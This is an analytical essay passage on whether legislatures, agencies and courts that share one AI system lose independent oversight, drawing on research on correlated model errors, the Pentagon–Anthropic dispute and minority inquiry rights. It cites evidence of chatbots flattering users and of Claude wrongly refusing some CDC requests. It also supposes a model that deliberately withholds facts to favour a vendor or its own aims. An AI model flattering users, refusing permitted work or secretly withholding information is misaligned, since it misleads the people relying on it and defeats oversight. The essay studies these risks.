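A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues (2025) use a measure of this kind in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, but theirs accounts for the probability a model gives to every option, not just its final choice.

However, chance is a slightly unfair standard because some questions are harder than others, and two people who had never met would both tend to miss the hard ones. A high score can therefore come from difficult questions as well as from a common source.

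### Models from rival companies make some of the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards and a task of matching résumés to jobs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched about a third of the time. Models made more similar errors if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. But the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies.

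Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure. They also had models grade other models' answers, and the graders gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for the graded models' accuracy. The same bias might arise if an agency used one AI system to draft a rule and a legislature used a similar one to review it, though the experiment did not test rule review.

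If the trend continues, a legislature won't be able to get an independent adviser just by choosing a different supplier from the executive. But more accurate models also have fewer mistakes to share. If each model in the earlier example got 95 questions right, and the second also got wrong four of the five questions the first got wrong, both would fail on only 4 questions instead of 12. However, a mistake by either model would be much harder to catch by asking the other.

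Asking many models may not help either. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch et al., 2026) tested whether polling models makes answers more truthful when nobody can easily check them. Even at 25 times the cost of asking once, polling did not consistently improve accuracy, and it often strengthened misconceptions the models shared.

Most of this work uses questions with a known answer, but much of government consists of questions without one. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, and compared many models' replies to a sample of them. In one test, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all of the 1,250 replies described time as either a river or a weaver. Across the sample, the average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 71% to 82%.

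Those percentages measure how similar two texts are in meaning and wording, and a memo supporting a policy can score as quite similar to one opposing it. The result is therefore stronger evidence that models frame a subject alike than that they reach the same conclusion. Framing still matters to a committee deciding what to investigate, because staff who receive the same suggested questions may not think of others.

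People share habits of thought too, and judges who went to the same few law schools are hardly independent. Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared people with AI models on standard creativity tests, which are very different from legal review, and found that different models' answers resembled each other much more than different people's answers did.

*Judge AI* (2026), the closest comparison with judges so far, gave a popular language model the same experimental cases that a group of human judges had decided. The model followed precedent more accurately than the judges did, and its decisions closely matched those of students. A court that followed the model's advice might therefore apply the law more consistently and accurately, but lose some of the variety among judges that lets one notice what others miss. The study didn't test whether judges would follow that advice.

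### Do professionals follow the advice?

Similar advice makes offices agree only if people act on it. Suppose a shared system gives a legislative aide and an agency lawyer the same wrong answer, and each accepts it half the time, independently of the other. Both will be misled one time in four. If each accepts it nine times in ten, both will be misled about four times in five.

Experiments with professionals give very different estimates of that acceptance. In a small 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six case descriptions and access to ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted plausible errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on their diagnoses, compared with 85% for the doctors who saw only correct recommendations. All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check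 its output, and they were free to ignore it.

An older and larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Current models would probably solve that problem, but the finding is about how people respond to a model's errors, not how often it makes them.

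Public officials have sometimes been more independent. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human, but the civil servants in the third experiment were not. The researchers suggest that the civil servants were more careful because of a recent scandal in which Dutch tax officials had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for benefit fraud.

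In another Dutch experiment, Selten and colleagues (2023) found that 124 police officers were more likely to trust and follow AI recommendations that confirmed their first judgment. Explaining the recommendation made no difference. If other officials behave the same way, a shared system would mainly reinforce existing agreement and do less to bring opponents together.

The best evidence from a working court comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. Researchers there randomly chose the cases in which one judge would see a computer-generated score of the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit another crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the scores did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. One judge can't represent the whole judiciary, and a risk score is much easier to disregard than a fluent memo that cites cases.

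Fluency matters because legislative and court staff mostly use AI to research and write. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write a short text on whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant set to favor one side. Those participants' texts leaned toward the assistant's side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterward. The participants had little at stake and no opposing lawyer to read their work, so the effect on a committee's staff could well be smaller.

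### What prompts, documents and reviewers change

Two offices with the same model ask it for different things. An agency lawyer may ask for the best defense of a regulation, while an aide to a hostile committee asks for the regulation's weakest points. The model can help both, much as lawyers on both sides of a case can use the same law library.

Chatbots' tendency to please the user may even preserve disagreement. Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Democratic and Republican staff who consult such a system may each become surer that they were right, which would harm their judgment but make the branches less likely to agree. A flaw that neither side suspects is a more serious danger to checks and balances, because neither side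 will ask the hostile questions that could expose it.

Two offices can also get different answers if one has private documents. A committee with a whistleblower's emails can get a better analysis than an agency whose leaders have never seen them. But the Senate's version of Copilot has no access to Senate files unless someone puts the information into a prompt, so its answers will otherwise draw on much the same material as anyone else's. If both offices load the same misleading agency report, they will share its errors whichever models they use. Legal research services draw on real cases, which makes invented ones less likely, but Jaitley and colleagues warn that other mistakes, such as misstating what a case decided, are harder to prevent.

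Human review helps most when the reviewer has information from other sources and a reason to look for errors. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, and both later told the Senate Judiciary Committee that their staff had used AI. Lawyers in the cases had spotted the errors because their clients stood to lose from them. Agencies and committees don't always have an opponent with a reason to check their work.

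Reviewers also tend to misjudge how much a second opinion is worth. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) studied radiologists who read chest X-rays alongside an AI system's predictions. On average, the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image. Officials might make a similar mistake if an agency's memo and a committee's memo agreed, counting them as two independent findings when the same model could have produced both.

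None of these experiments included a legislature, an agency and a court checking one another. The studies of models show that different systems share many errors on test questions. The studies of people show that some professionals follow wrong advice and others largely ignore it, but they don't yet explain the difference well enough to predict what a senator's aide or a judge's clerk would do.

A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could give the same flawed regulation to groups of legislative staff, agency lawyers and law clerks. Some groups would share a model, while others would use different models or none, and the researchers would count how often all three offices missed the flaw. They would also need to vary whether participants belonged to rival parties, since a partisan motive to look for errors might make up for some of the judgment lost by sharing a system.

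## How is a shared AI system like a ruling party, and how is it different?

Nobody has yet tested whether a legislature, an agency and a court that use the same AI system miss the same abuses. But we can follow a single mistake through different arrangements of government and ask who would notice it and who would act. The invented example below draws on the party cases and the experiments with AI, but we reasoned out its results rather than observing them.

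### One unlawful payment in five settings

Congress gives a transport agency $50 million to repair bridges, and the agency spends $12 million of it on cameras that photograph every driver who crosses. Agencies may spend money only for the purposes Congress set, so the agency's lawyers write a memo arguing that the cameras count as repairs because engineers could use the pictures to spot cracks. The lawyers are wrong because they have overlooked a definition, forty pages after the grant, that limits "repair" to work on a bridge's structure.

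Suppose rival parties hold the presidency and Congress, and each branch has its own advisers. A committee chair asks the committee's lawyers about the memo, and they read the whole statute, find the definition and report it. The chair can subpoena the agency's emails and has an election to win, so the committee holds a hearing. This meets all three conditions of a working check. If the lawyers had missed the definition too, a court could still have caught the error, provided someone with the right to sue brought a case.

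If the president's party also holds Congress, the committee's lawyers still find the same definition. The only thing missing is the chair's motive to challenge it publicly, so the chair mentions it privately to the White House or lets it drop. Minority members of the committee can publish the definition and complain, but they can't force the agency to hand over its emails. A court can still rule against the agency, and a later majority can reopen the matter.

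In a party-state, the leadership has approved the cameras before anyone writes a memo, and the ministry's lawyers know what they have to conclude. The legislature's finance committee has the formal power to object, but its chairman ranks below the official who approved the cameras. He has no motive to object, and the party has replaced his judgment with its own. Many people may privately realize that the spending is unlawful, but the violation comes to light only if another ministry wants the money, or if the official falls from favor and the party's inspectors look for offenses.

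Now suppose rival parties hold the branches again, but the agency's lawyers and the committee's staff use the same AI system. The system helped draft the memo and failed to connect the grant with the definition. The chair wants to embarrass the president, so an aide asks the system whether the agency could lawfully buy the cameras. The aide gets the same wrong answer, and the committee drops the matter. It has the power and the motive to act, but it has misjudged the law. A law clerk who consults the same system may make the same mistake. The error can still come out through people who approach the law another way, such as an aide who reads the whole statute, a driver's lawyer, or a bridge contractor who wonders where the money went.

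When one party controls both branches and they share an AI system, oversight fails in both motive and judgment, and each failure helps to hide the other. The chair doesn't want a scandal, so nobody asks the awkward question that would bring up the definition. The system's answer also gives the chair an honest reason not to look further. Minority members may be suspicious, but they consult the same system and can't demand the emails. If they win the next election, they'll have the power and the motive to investigate but may still find nothing.

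Some made-up numbers illustrate how the failures combine. Congress exposes the error only if its staff spot it and the chair then acts, so the chance of exposure is the chances of those two steps multiplied together. Suppose staff with separate advisers spot 80% of such errors and staff who share the agency's system spot 40%, as in the earlier example of two models. Suppose also that a rival chair acts on 90% of what the staff find and an allied chair acts on 20%.

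| Chance that Congress exposes the error | Rival parties | One party |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate advisers** | 72% | 16% |
| **One AI system** | 36% | 8% |

On these numbers, sharing a party does more harm than sharing an AI system, unless staff who share the system catch fewer than about 18% of the errors. An election that brings in a rival party raises the chance of exposure from 8% to 36%, which is still only half the chance with separate advisers.

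The calculation leaves out an important link between wanting to act on an error and spotting it. Rival staff look harder and ask more hostile questions, so they would probably spot more than 40% of the errors, and allied staff would probably spot fewer.

### Similar analysis in place of discipline

A party holds the branches together by controlling careers, whereas offices that share an AI system agree without such enforcement because they have received similar analysis. An official who notices the definition usually loses nothing by pointing it out, so this kind of unity is easier to break. It is also easier to fall into, because an official who would resist a party leader's order has no reason to resist what looks like a good research assistant.

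Leaders could also use AI to impose discipline. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* predicts that presidents could use it as a "cognitive proxy" that applies their preferences at every level of the executive branch. Such a system would do a party's work within that one branch, on behalf of a known leader.

A party has aims, and its abuses usually benefit its leaders or supporters, so opponents know roughly where to look. A shared AI system's mistakes need not favor anyone. The system that overlooked the definition might classify a lawful payment as illegal when a committee consults it about another case. Such mistakes are probably less harmful on average than a party's abuses, because nobody chose them for their benefits. But people can learn to exploit them for their own aims, even though the system has none. An agency lawyer who discovers that the system seldom connects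 a grant with a distant definition can write memos that use this weakness to the agency's advantage, and other offices that consult the system will tend to approve them.

### Visibility, opposition and reach

Voters can see when one party runs several branches, because party names are on the ballot and votes in Congress are public. They have much more trouble finding out which software the branches share. FedScoop reports that neither the Senate's AI policy nor its system for assessing the risks of AI tools is public. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, which follows technology in Congress, told the outlet that neither chamber publishes a list of the tools it has approved. In the bridge example, a voter would know that one party ran both the agency and the committee, but probably not that both had consulted the same system.

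In a democracy, a ruling party also faces an opposition that wants to replace it. An AI system has commercial competitors, but no institution has the job of contradicting it in committee. The opposition party is poorly placed to do this, because its staff are likely to use the same few products, and even rival companies' models make many of the same errors. People who work from other sources come closest to an opposition, including litigants' lawyers, reporters with leaked documents and the many judges who seldom use AI.

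Party control is strong but selective, as when China's leaders settled the structure of the Civil Code and left most of its wording to specialists. AI can advise on the small questions that no party secretary would bother with. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Nicholas Caputo, 2026) reports that US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact. Many of those uses probably have little to do with checks between branches, and officials can often ignore a system's recommendations. AI could therefore unite the branches across more questions than a party does, but less firmly on each.

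### Can unused judgment come back?

Officials who have worked under a dominant party can recover their independence fairly quickly. Mexico's justices began ruling against the PRI as soon as it lost control of one chamber of Congress, and when the Soviet legislature revived, some deputies already knew how to run an inquiry. These officials had kept their skills because one-party rule had mostly only made it dangerous or pointless to use them.

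Officials who rely on AI for a task may lose the skill to do it, or never learn it. A law clerk who has always used software to summarize long statutes can't start reading them well the day the court stops trusting it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process in the economy, where people and firms invest less in learning a task once they expect machines to take it over. If the same happens in government, Congress could keep all its legal powers and regain a strong motive to use them, but find that few of its staff could check an agency's legal argument without AI.

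This loss is possible but has not yet been observed. Most of the federal judges who answered the 2025 survey used AI less than weekly or not at all, and nearly everyone senior in government learned the work without it. The risk is greater for people starting their careers now.

### Does the opposition really see the abuse?

The bridge example suggests that the opposition under one party sees the abuse but lacks the power to act, while under a shared AI system it may have the power and the motive but miss the abuse. Both claims are broadly right but need qualifying.

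The idea that a shared party damages officials' motives but not their judgment fits abuses that happen in public. Democrats could list hundreds of alleged abuses in immigration enforcement in 2025 and 2026, but couldn't compel anyone to testify about them. However, many abuses leave evidence only in government files. Without a subpoena, the minority can't read the emails in which officials discuss the real purpose of the bridge cameras, so under unified control it often suspects much more than it can prove. In a party-state, the distinction fails completely because the damage to motive also damages judgment. Chinese officials in 1958 had such strong motives to confirm false harvest figures that leaders in Beijing could no longer learn the true ones.

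Branches of government have relied on the same advice before, without AI. In October 2002 Congress authorized war against Iraq after American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Democrats held the Senate and could have refused a Republican president, but 29 of their 50 senators voted for the war. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the intelligence did not support most of the estimate's main judgments. The Senate had relied on executive branch agencies for both the facts and their interpretation.

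Senators also had less motive to question the estimate in 2002, because elections were a few weeks away and many Democrats feared looking weak. The estimate included a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau on the nuclear question, so senators who read it closely could have seen that the experts disagreed. An AI system may give a single confident answer and not mention any dissent unless someone asks.

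Judges have deferred to experts for similar reasons. In the 1984 *Chevron* case, which depended partly on technical questions about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted in the Court's private deliberations, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo quotes this to show how hard it is for generalists to oversee specialists. Stevens could rule either way and had no election to worry about, but on such questions he relied on the judgment of the agency he was reviewing.

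A strong motive can make up for some of the damage to judgment. An aide who badly wants a scandal may ask the AI system for ten reasons the cameras could be illegal, and the definition may be among them. Better judgment does much less to strengthen a weak motive, because an allied chair who is certain that the cameras are illegal still has the same reasons to do nothing.

The two failures also leave different records. When a majority refuses to investigate something, members of the minority usually complain, and they can follow up on those complaints if they later win control. When every office misses an error, there are no complaints to follow up on. Researchers could look at abuses that eventually come to light and check whether anyone in another branch objected at the time. If a growing share had drawn no objection, even when rival parties held the branches, that would fit the worry about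 shared AI. It would not prove it, because the same pattern would appear if officials had become better at hiding abuses.

### The executive sets terms for suppliers

In the bridge example, the AI system was outside politics, and no branch could influence the answers it gave the others. In practice, the executive branch is a very large customer of the AI companies, and it has used that position to set conditions on what their models contain and to punish a supplier that refused its terms.

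President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, July 23, 2025) directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful about facts and are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers, though the order allows exceptions for national security systems.

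The president's Office of Management and Budget then turned these principles into contract terms. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules and told them to let staff report answers that violate the principles. A supplier that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains. The guidance expires in December 2027. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (May 2026) passed the requirements on to the department's contracting officers.

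Few people would object to truthful, nonpartisan AI, and a president's opponents could benefit from it as much as the president. But an agency, as the customer, is the first to judge whether an answer is biased. If the transport agency's staff received an answer from a model that the bridge cameras were illegal and probably meant for surveillance, someone at that same agency could report the answer as ideological.

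The order governs purchases by agencies, not by Congress or the courts. It could still affect those two branches if a company found it cheaper to change its main model than to build a separate one for agencies. But companies can build separate models, as Anthropic already does with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government put much stronger pressure on Anthropic in early 2026. That January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require that its AI contracts let it use models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a February meeting at which Hegseth told the company that other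 vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court noted that the first threat implied that the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential to national security.

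On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later. Agencies began to comply the same day. The State Department's instructions were to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury, the health department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also barred Claude within days.

The order's effects formally extended beyond the executive branch. Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that when GSA, the purchasing agency, ended its $1 deal with Anthropic, the contracts stopped being available to all three branches. An executive agency had withdrawn an offer to Congress and the courts because of a dispute between the president and a supplier. This probably made little practical difference, since GSA (2025) had told both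 to buy Claude through their own contracts and neither seems to have bought much that way. Agencies regained access to Claude in March, and by the summer FedScoop was reporting that millions of federal employees had been using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under GSA's deals.

Two courts then reached opposite results on the designation, which the Pentagon had made under two different laws. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and the court found no reason to think Anthropic would do so. Once the Pentagon has its copy of Claude, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what officials ask it.

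On September 25, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about regulating AI.

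The rulings are partly compatible, because the California court was mainly concerned with tampering after delivery and the D.C. Circuit with what Anthropic had built in before delivery. They are harder to reconcile on whether the government was punishing speech. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

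Party ties can't fully explain how the judges divided. President Trump appointed both judges in the D.C. majority, and President Biden appointed the California judge, Rita Lin. But George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed the D.C. dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson. At the oral argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called such models "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model. If unpredictability and a loss of trust justify excluding a supplier, the executive could use the same argument against almost any AI company after a dispute.

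### What connects these events to the Senate?

In March 2026, the month after Trump's order, the Senate approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for work with its data, but not Claude. There is no documented link between the order and the Senate's decision. The Senate's memo, which 404 Media published in full, doesn't mention Claude or the Pentagon dispute.

The Senate may have omitted Claude for ordinary reasons. Copilot was already part of the Senate's Microsoft software. The three products were also the first approved for official data under a framework the Senate had adopted only in October 2025, so Claude may not have completed the process. The House's policy is further evidence against a White House campaign, since Republicans controlled both chambers and The Washington Post reported in August that the House still permitted Claude.

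The record documents the president's influence on executive agencies in detail and shows that this influence extended to GSA's offer to the other branches, but it shows no influence on Congress's own choice of tools. The Pentagon did not rely on the July 2025 order when it designated Anthropic, although Trump called the firm a "woke company" when he banned it.

The executive could influence Congress indirectly by pressuring an AI supplier. Anthropic told the California court that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Any company facing such a loss has a reason to make its models more agreeable to the executive, and congressional staff might then use those models to investigate the executive. There is no public evidence that a supplier has done this, but the possibility gives the executive, like a ruling party, a way to influence what people in other branches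 conclude without changing their legal powers.

### When the likeness becomes closer

Suppose the bridge cameras' manufacturer also makes the AI system and has trained it to protect sales. The aide who asks for ten reasons why the cameras could be illegal would get ten weak ones, because the system leaves out the definition on purpose. Hostile questions can expose an unintentional blind spot, but they are much less effective on an adviser that is deliberately withholding information. The system's errors would also all favor the same side, as a party's do.

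If a shared AI model were built to favor a government, or had acquired aims of its own in training and acted to protect them, each office using it would be relying on something like the party groups inside Chinese ministries and courts. Chinese officials know that the party group exists and who belongs to it, but legislators and judges using a secretly partisan AI system would not know that they had anything to resist.

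Companies already deliberately shape how their models behave, though not for such purposes. The D.C. Circuit quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on training that gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". The principles behind that training include avoiding harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. The setting that stops the House's Copilot from criticizing politicians treats the parties equally, but it probably hinders the opposition more, because criticizing the people in power is a larger part of the opposition's job.

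How easily a supplier could favor someone depends on what happens after delivery. The Pentagon's copies of Claude don't change, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, so a supplier would have to hide any favoritism from those tests. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that monitor use and can sometimes intervene. House offices seem to buy ordinary subscriptions, so they probably have less control over the AI they use than the Pentagon does.

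### Haven't the branches always shared their sources?

Long before chatbots, legislators, officials and judges studied at the same law schools, searched the same legal databases and read the same newspapers. This led them to make some of the same mistakes, but the checks between them survived. If that much sharing was tolerable, a shared AI system may be too.

The objection is right that independence was never complete, and the Iraq vote shows how much damage a shared source can do even without AI. But for a check to work, reviewers only need to make different enough mistakes that they catch some of each other's, which is a much lower standard than complete independence.

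But a shared source matters more when it does more of the reasoning. A law school teaches a method, but two graduates can apply it to the same statute and disagree. A database supplies the text of the bridge law, but each lawyer still has to read it. An AI system can supply the conclusion, the argument for it and the draft letter. Two offices that accept its work rely on the same reading of the law, whereas one of them might have noticed the definition if each had read the law independently.

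This is a difference of degree. Lawyers also copy conclusions from textbooks and case summaries, and some never read the originals. An aide who uses AI only to find the relevant sections, and then reads them, is hardly more dependent than one who uses a database. The danger comes from accepting finished conclusions, and the experiments with professionals give conflicting results on how often people do that.

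### Could AI make the checks stronger?

Agencies are hard to oversee partly because their decisions are long and technical. Caputo gives the example of a federal limit on fine particles in the air. Changing that one number took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and required a 200-page published explanation. He argues that AI could let Congress, courts and the public search such records with little effort and find the assumptions on which an agency's conclusion depends. Overseers could then examine whether a decision was sound, as well as whether the agency had followed the correct procedure.

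If he is right, a shared AI system could expose more abuses than separate human advisers do, even if everyone who relies on it shares its mistakes. Suppose agencies write 100 unlawful memos and a committee's lawyers have time to read only 5. If they recognize 80% of the errors they read, they catch 4. A shared system that reads all 100 and recognizes only 40% catches 40. That tenfold gain would outweigh the system's lack of independence.

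The other 60 memos are the problem, because a shared system tends to miss the same kinds of error every time, and an agency with access to it can test a memo before sending it. When human reviewers read a few memos at random, agencies can't be sure which ones will be examined. With a shared system, agencies could over time learn to justify unlawful spending with arguments the system accepts. Shared AI might therefore make ordinary abuses rarer but leave a smaller number of well-designed ones very unlikely to be caught.

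AI could also protect the law by refusing to break it. The Lawfare article warns that systems designed for obedience would not refuse an unlawful order, resign over it or tell a reporter, as human officials can. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions, especially in government, while otherwise serving the official who instructs them. The Lawfare article goes further and considers whether the executive's AI systems could report abuses to Congress or comply automatically with subpoenas and court orders.

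A law-following agent would be most useful when everyone knows that an order is illegal and someone wants it carried out anyway. It would refuse regardless of party or career, so it could replace the motive to resist that one-party government takes away. But it would help little in the case of the bridge cameras, where the agency's order comes with a legal memo. An agent that overlooks the same definition would make the payment, and one that treated government lawyers' opinions as binding would pay even if it found the definition.

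The Pentagon dispute also suggests how an executive might respond to refusals. Hegseth demanded the use of Claude for every lawful purpose, which on its face would still let a model refuse unlawful orders. But someone has to decide what is lawful, and he objected to giving any vendor a veto. His concern about mistaken refusals had some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A civil servant who wrongly refuses an order usually delays one decision, but the same mistake in a shared system could block that kind of decision in every office that uses it.

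## Would the remedies for one-party control work against a shared AI system?

Most remedies for one-party control give a power to people who already want to use it. In the best-known example, Article 44 of Germany's constitution (the Basic Law) requires the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one. A parliamentary majority seldom wants to investigate the government it supports, so Article 44 gives that power to members who do.

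*Federal Constitutional Court Defines the Power of Parliamentary Minorities* traces the idea of a minority's right to an inquiry to the sociologist Max Weber. The Weimar constitution of 1919 let one-fifth of the members demand an inquiry and ask for specific evidence, and the Basic Law later raised the threshold to a quarter. In 2002 the Constitutional Court ruled that the minority must also have a say in what evidence a committee takes. Otherwise a majority could agree to an inquiry and then refuse to call the minority's witnesses.

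### When the opposition is too small or too divided

After Germany's 2013 election, a coalition of the two largest parties left the opposition with 127 of 631 seats in the Bundestag. A Bundestag briefing put the quarter of members needed to force an inquiry at 158. The coalition agreed to lower the threshold to 120 for that term, and the Bundestag held five inquiries, three of them at the minority's request. But the coalition could have refused. In 2016 the Constitutional Court held that the Basic Law did not require special rights for a small opposition.

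A larger opposition can also lack the votes for an inquiry. The Greens and the Left want one into the expensive masks that Jens Spahn bought as health minister during the pandemic. The Bundestag set up a general commission on the pandemic instead, according to its newspaper, Das Parlament. Piechotta, Dahmen and colleagues (2025), in *Fragen zur Maskenbeschaffung an die Bundesregierung*, complained that the government was still withholding central documents. Particle.news' *Greens and Left Launch Confidential Push for Bundestag Mask Inquiry* reports that the two parties were about nine votes short of an inquiry, having refused to rely on the far-right AfD, the largest opposition party.

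German states have similar rights. Hesse's constitutional court ruled in October 2025 that when part of a minority's request is unconstitutional, the majority must still allow an inquiry into the lawful parts if these preserve the essentials (Staatsgerichtshof Hessen's *Leitsätze zum Urteil des Staatsgerichtshofs vom 22. Oktober 2025* (2025)). Rhineland-Palatinate has made its right harder to use by raising the threshold from a fifth to a quarter. The bill that carried this into ordinary law, Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz's *Landesgesetz zur Änderung des Untersuchungsausschussgesetzes und der Geschäftsordnung des Landtags Rheinland-Pfalz* (2026), raised the number of signatures required from 21 to 26 in a parliament of 101. It also applied the higher threshold to members who want to contest a committee's refusal of evidence.

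### What the minority can do in Congress

The American minority has many small powers but no large one that is secure. Rapallo (2026) surveys them in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress*, drawing on more than twenty years as a congressional investigator. A 1928 law comes closest to the German right, requiring agencies to supply "any information" that seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five of its Senate counterpart, request.

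Agencies honored some of these requests in 2016, but the Trump administration stopped doing so in 2017. House Democrats sued for records of the president's lease on a government building in Washington. An appeals court ruled in 2020 that they could sue, but the dispute lasted seven years and ended only after the Biden administration handed over most of the records. The Supreme Court then vacated the appeals court's decision. In 2023 the House majority adopted a rule that one of the seven members must be the committee's chair, who belongs to the majority.

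House majorities have weakened other minority powers just as easily. Any member can introduce a resolution of inquiry, which asks the executive for information. If a committee doesn't act on it within 14 legislative days, supporters can force a vote of the whole House. In April 2025 Democrats used such resolutions to ask about Defense Secretary Hegseth's discussion of military strikes in a group chat. Republicans responded with a rule under which the next five months did not count as legislative days, and later extended it through the rest of the Congress. Democrats had taken similar steps under President Biden. Minority rights are safer in a constitution than in the House's rules because a majority can change those rules quickly.

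Rapallo still finds that minorities can accomplish more than they usually attempt. In July 2025, for example, a Democrat's motion to subpoena the Epstein files passed a House subcommittee by 8 votes to 2, but it passed because Republicans voted for it.

Opposition rights can also go beyond investigation and give the losers of an election some power to govern. Fontana (2009) considers the objections that such rights may produce stalemate and may help parties that want to destroy democracy, which Fontana calls the Weimar problem. Germany can't design its rules to avoid the Weimar problem, because a right that any quarter of the members can use would be available to the AfD if it won a few more seats.

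### An opposition that consults the same system

The made-up numbers for the bridge cameras roughly illustrate what a German-style right would add when one party holds both branches. If the minority can open its own inquiry and acts on its findings as readily as a rival chair would, the chance of exposing an error rises from 16% to 72% with separate advisers, and from 8% to 36% with a shared AI system. The chance is four and a half times as high in both cases, but with a shared system nearly two-thirds of such errors still stay hidden.

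So opposition rights would still be valuable against a shared system. They give power to people with a motive to use it, and they can also uncover facts. For example, an inquiry might obtain an email in which an engineer says the cameras can't detect cracks, which nobody could learn from reading the statute. However, a large inquiry collects more documents than its staff can read. If they let the agency's AI system choose which ones matter, the inquiry may again miss what the system misses.

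A minority party can expose errors in an executive branch report by doing its own analysis, as a case from 2004 shows. The State Department had reported that terrorism declined in 2003, and a senior official cited this as proof that the United States was winning. Henry Waxman, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, compared the incidents in the report with public reporting on terrorist attacks. According to Rapallo, Waxman found that significant attacks had risen by more than 35% since 2001. Secretary of State Colin Powell admitted a "big mistake" and issued a new report. Waxman needed only a second source and someone to do the comparison, not a subpoena. Even an accurate chatbot summary of the original report would probably have repeated the wrong numbers.

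### Protected officials and independent auditors

Civil service laws bar politicians from dismissing career officials for their views. This protects officials' motive to resist, since they can object to an unlawful order without losing their salaries. Rapallo shows the limits of this protection with the inspectors general whom President Trump fired in January 2025 despite a law restricting their removal. More than 320,000 federal employees also left, voluntarily or not, during his first year back in office.

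Job security alone doesn't help officials notice a problem, but experienced officials know things that are not in any memo. A bridge engineer with twenty years in the agency may know immediately that the cameras are useless for repairs, whatever the legal analysis concludes. The civil service therefore also helps against a shared AI system, as long as experienced officials stay and agencies still ask them.

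Independent auditing transfers better to a shared AI system because an auditor's main job is to supply a separate judgment. Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974, during a fight with President Nixon over spending, so that it would no longer depend on the president's budget office for figures. In 1994, when Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency, the office still publicly estimated that President Clinton's health plan would add more than $70 billion to deficits over six years. The administration had predicted savings of nearly $60 billion.

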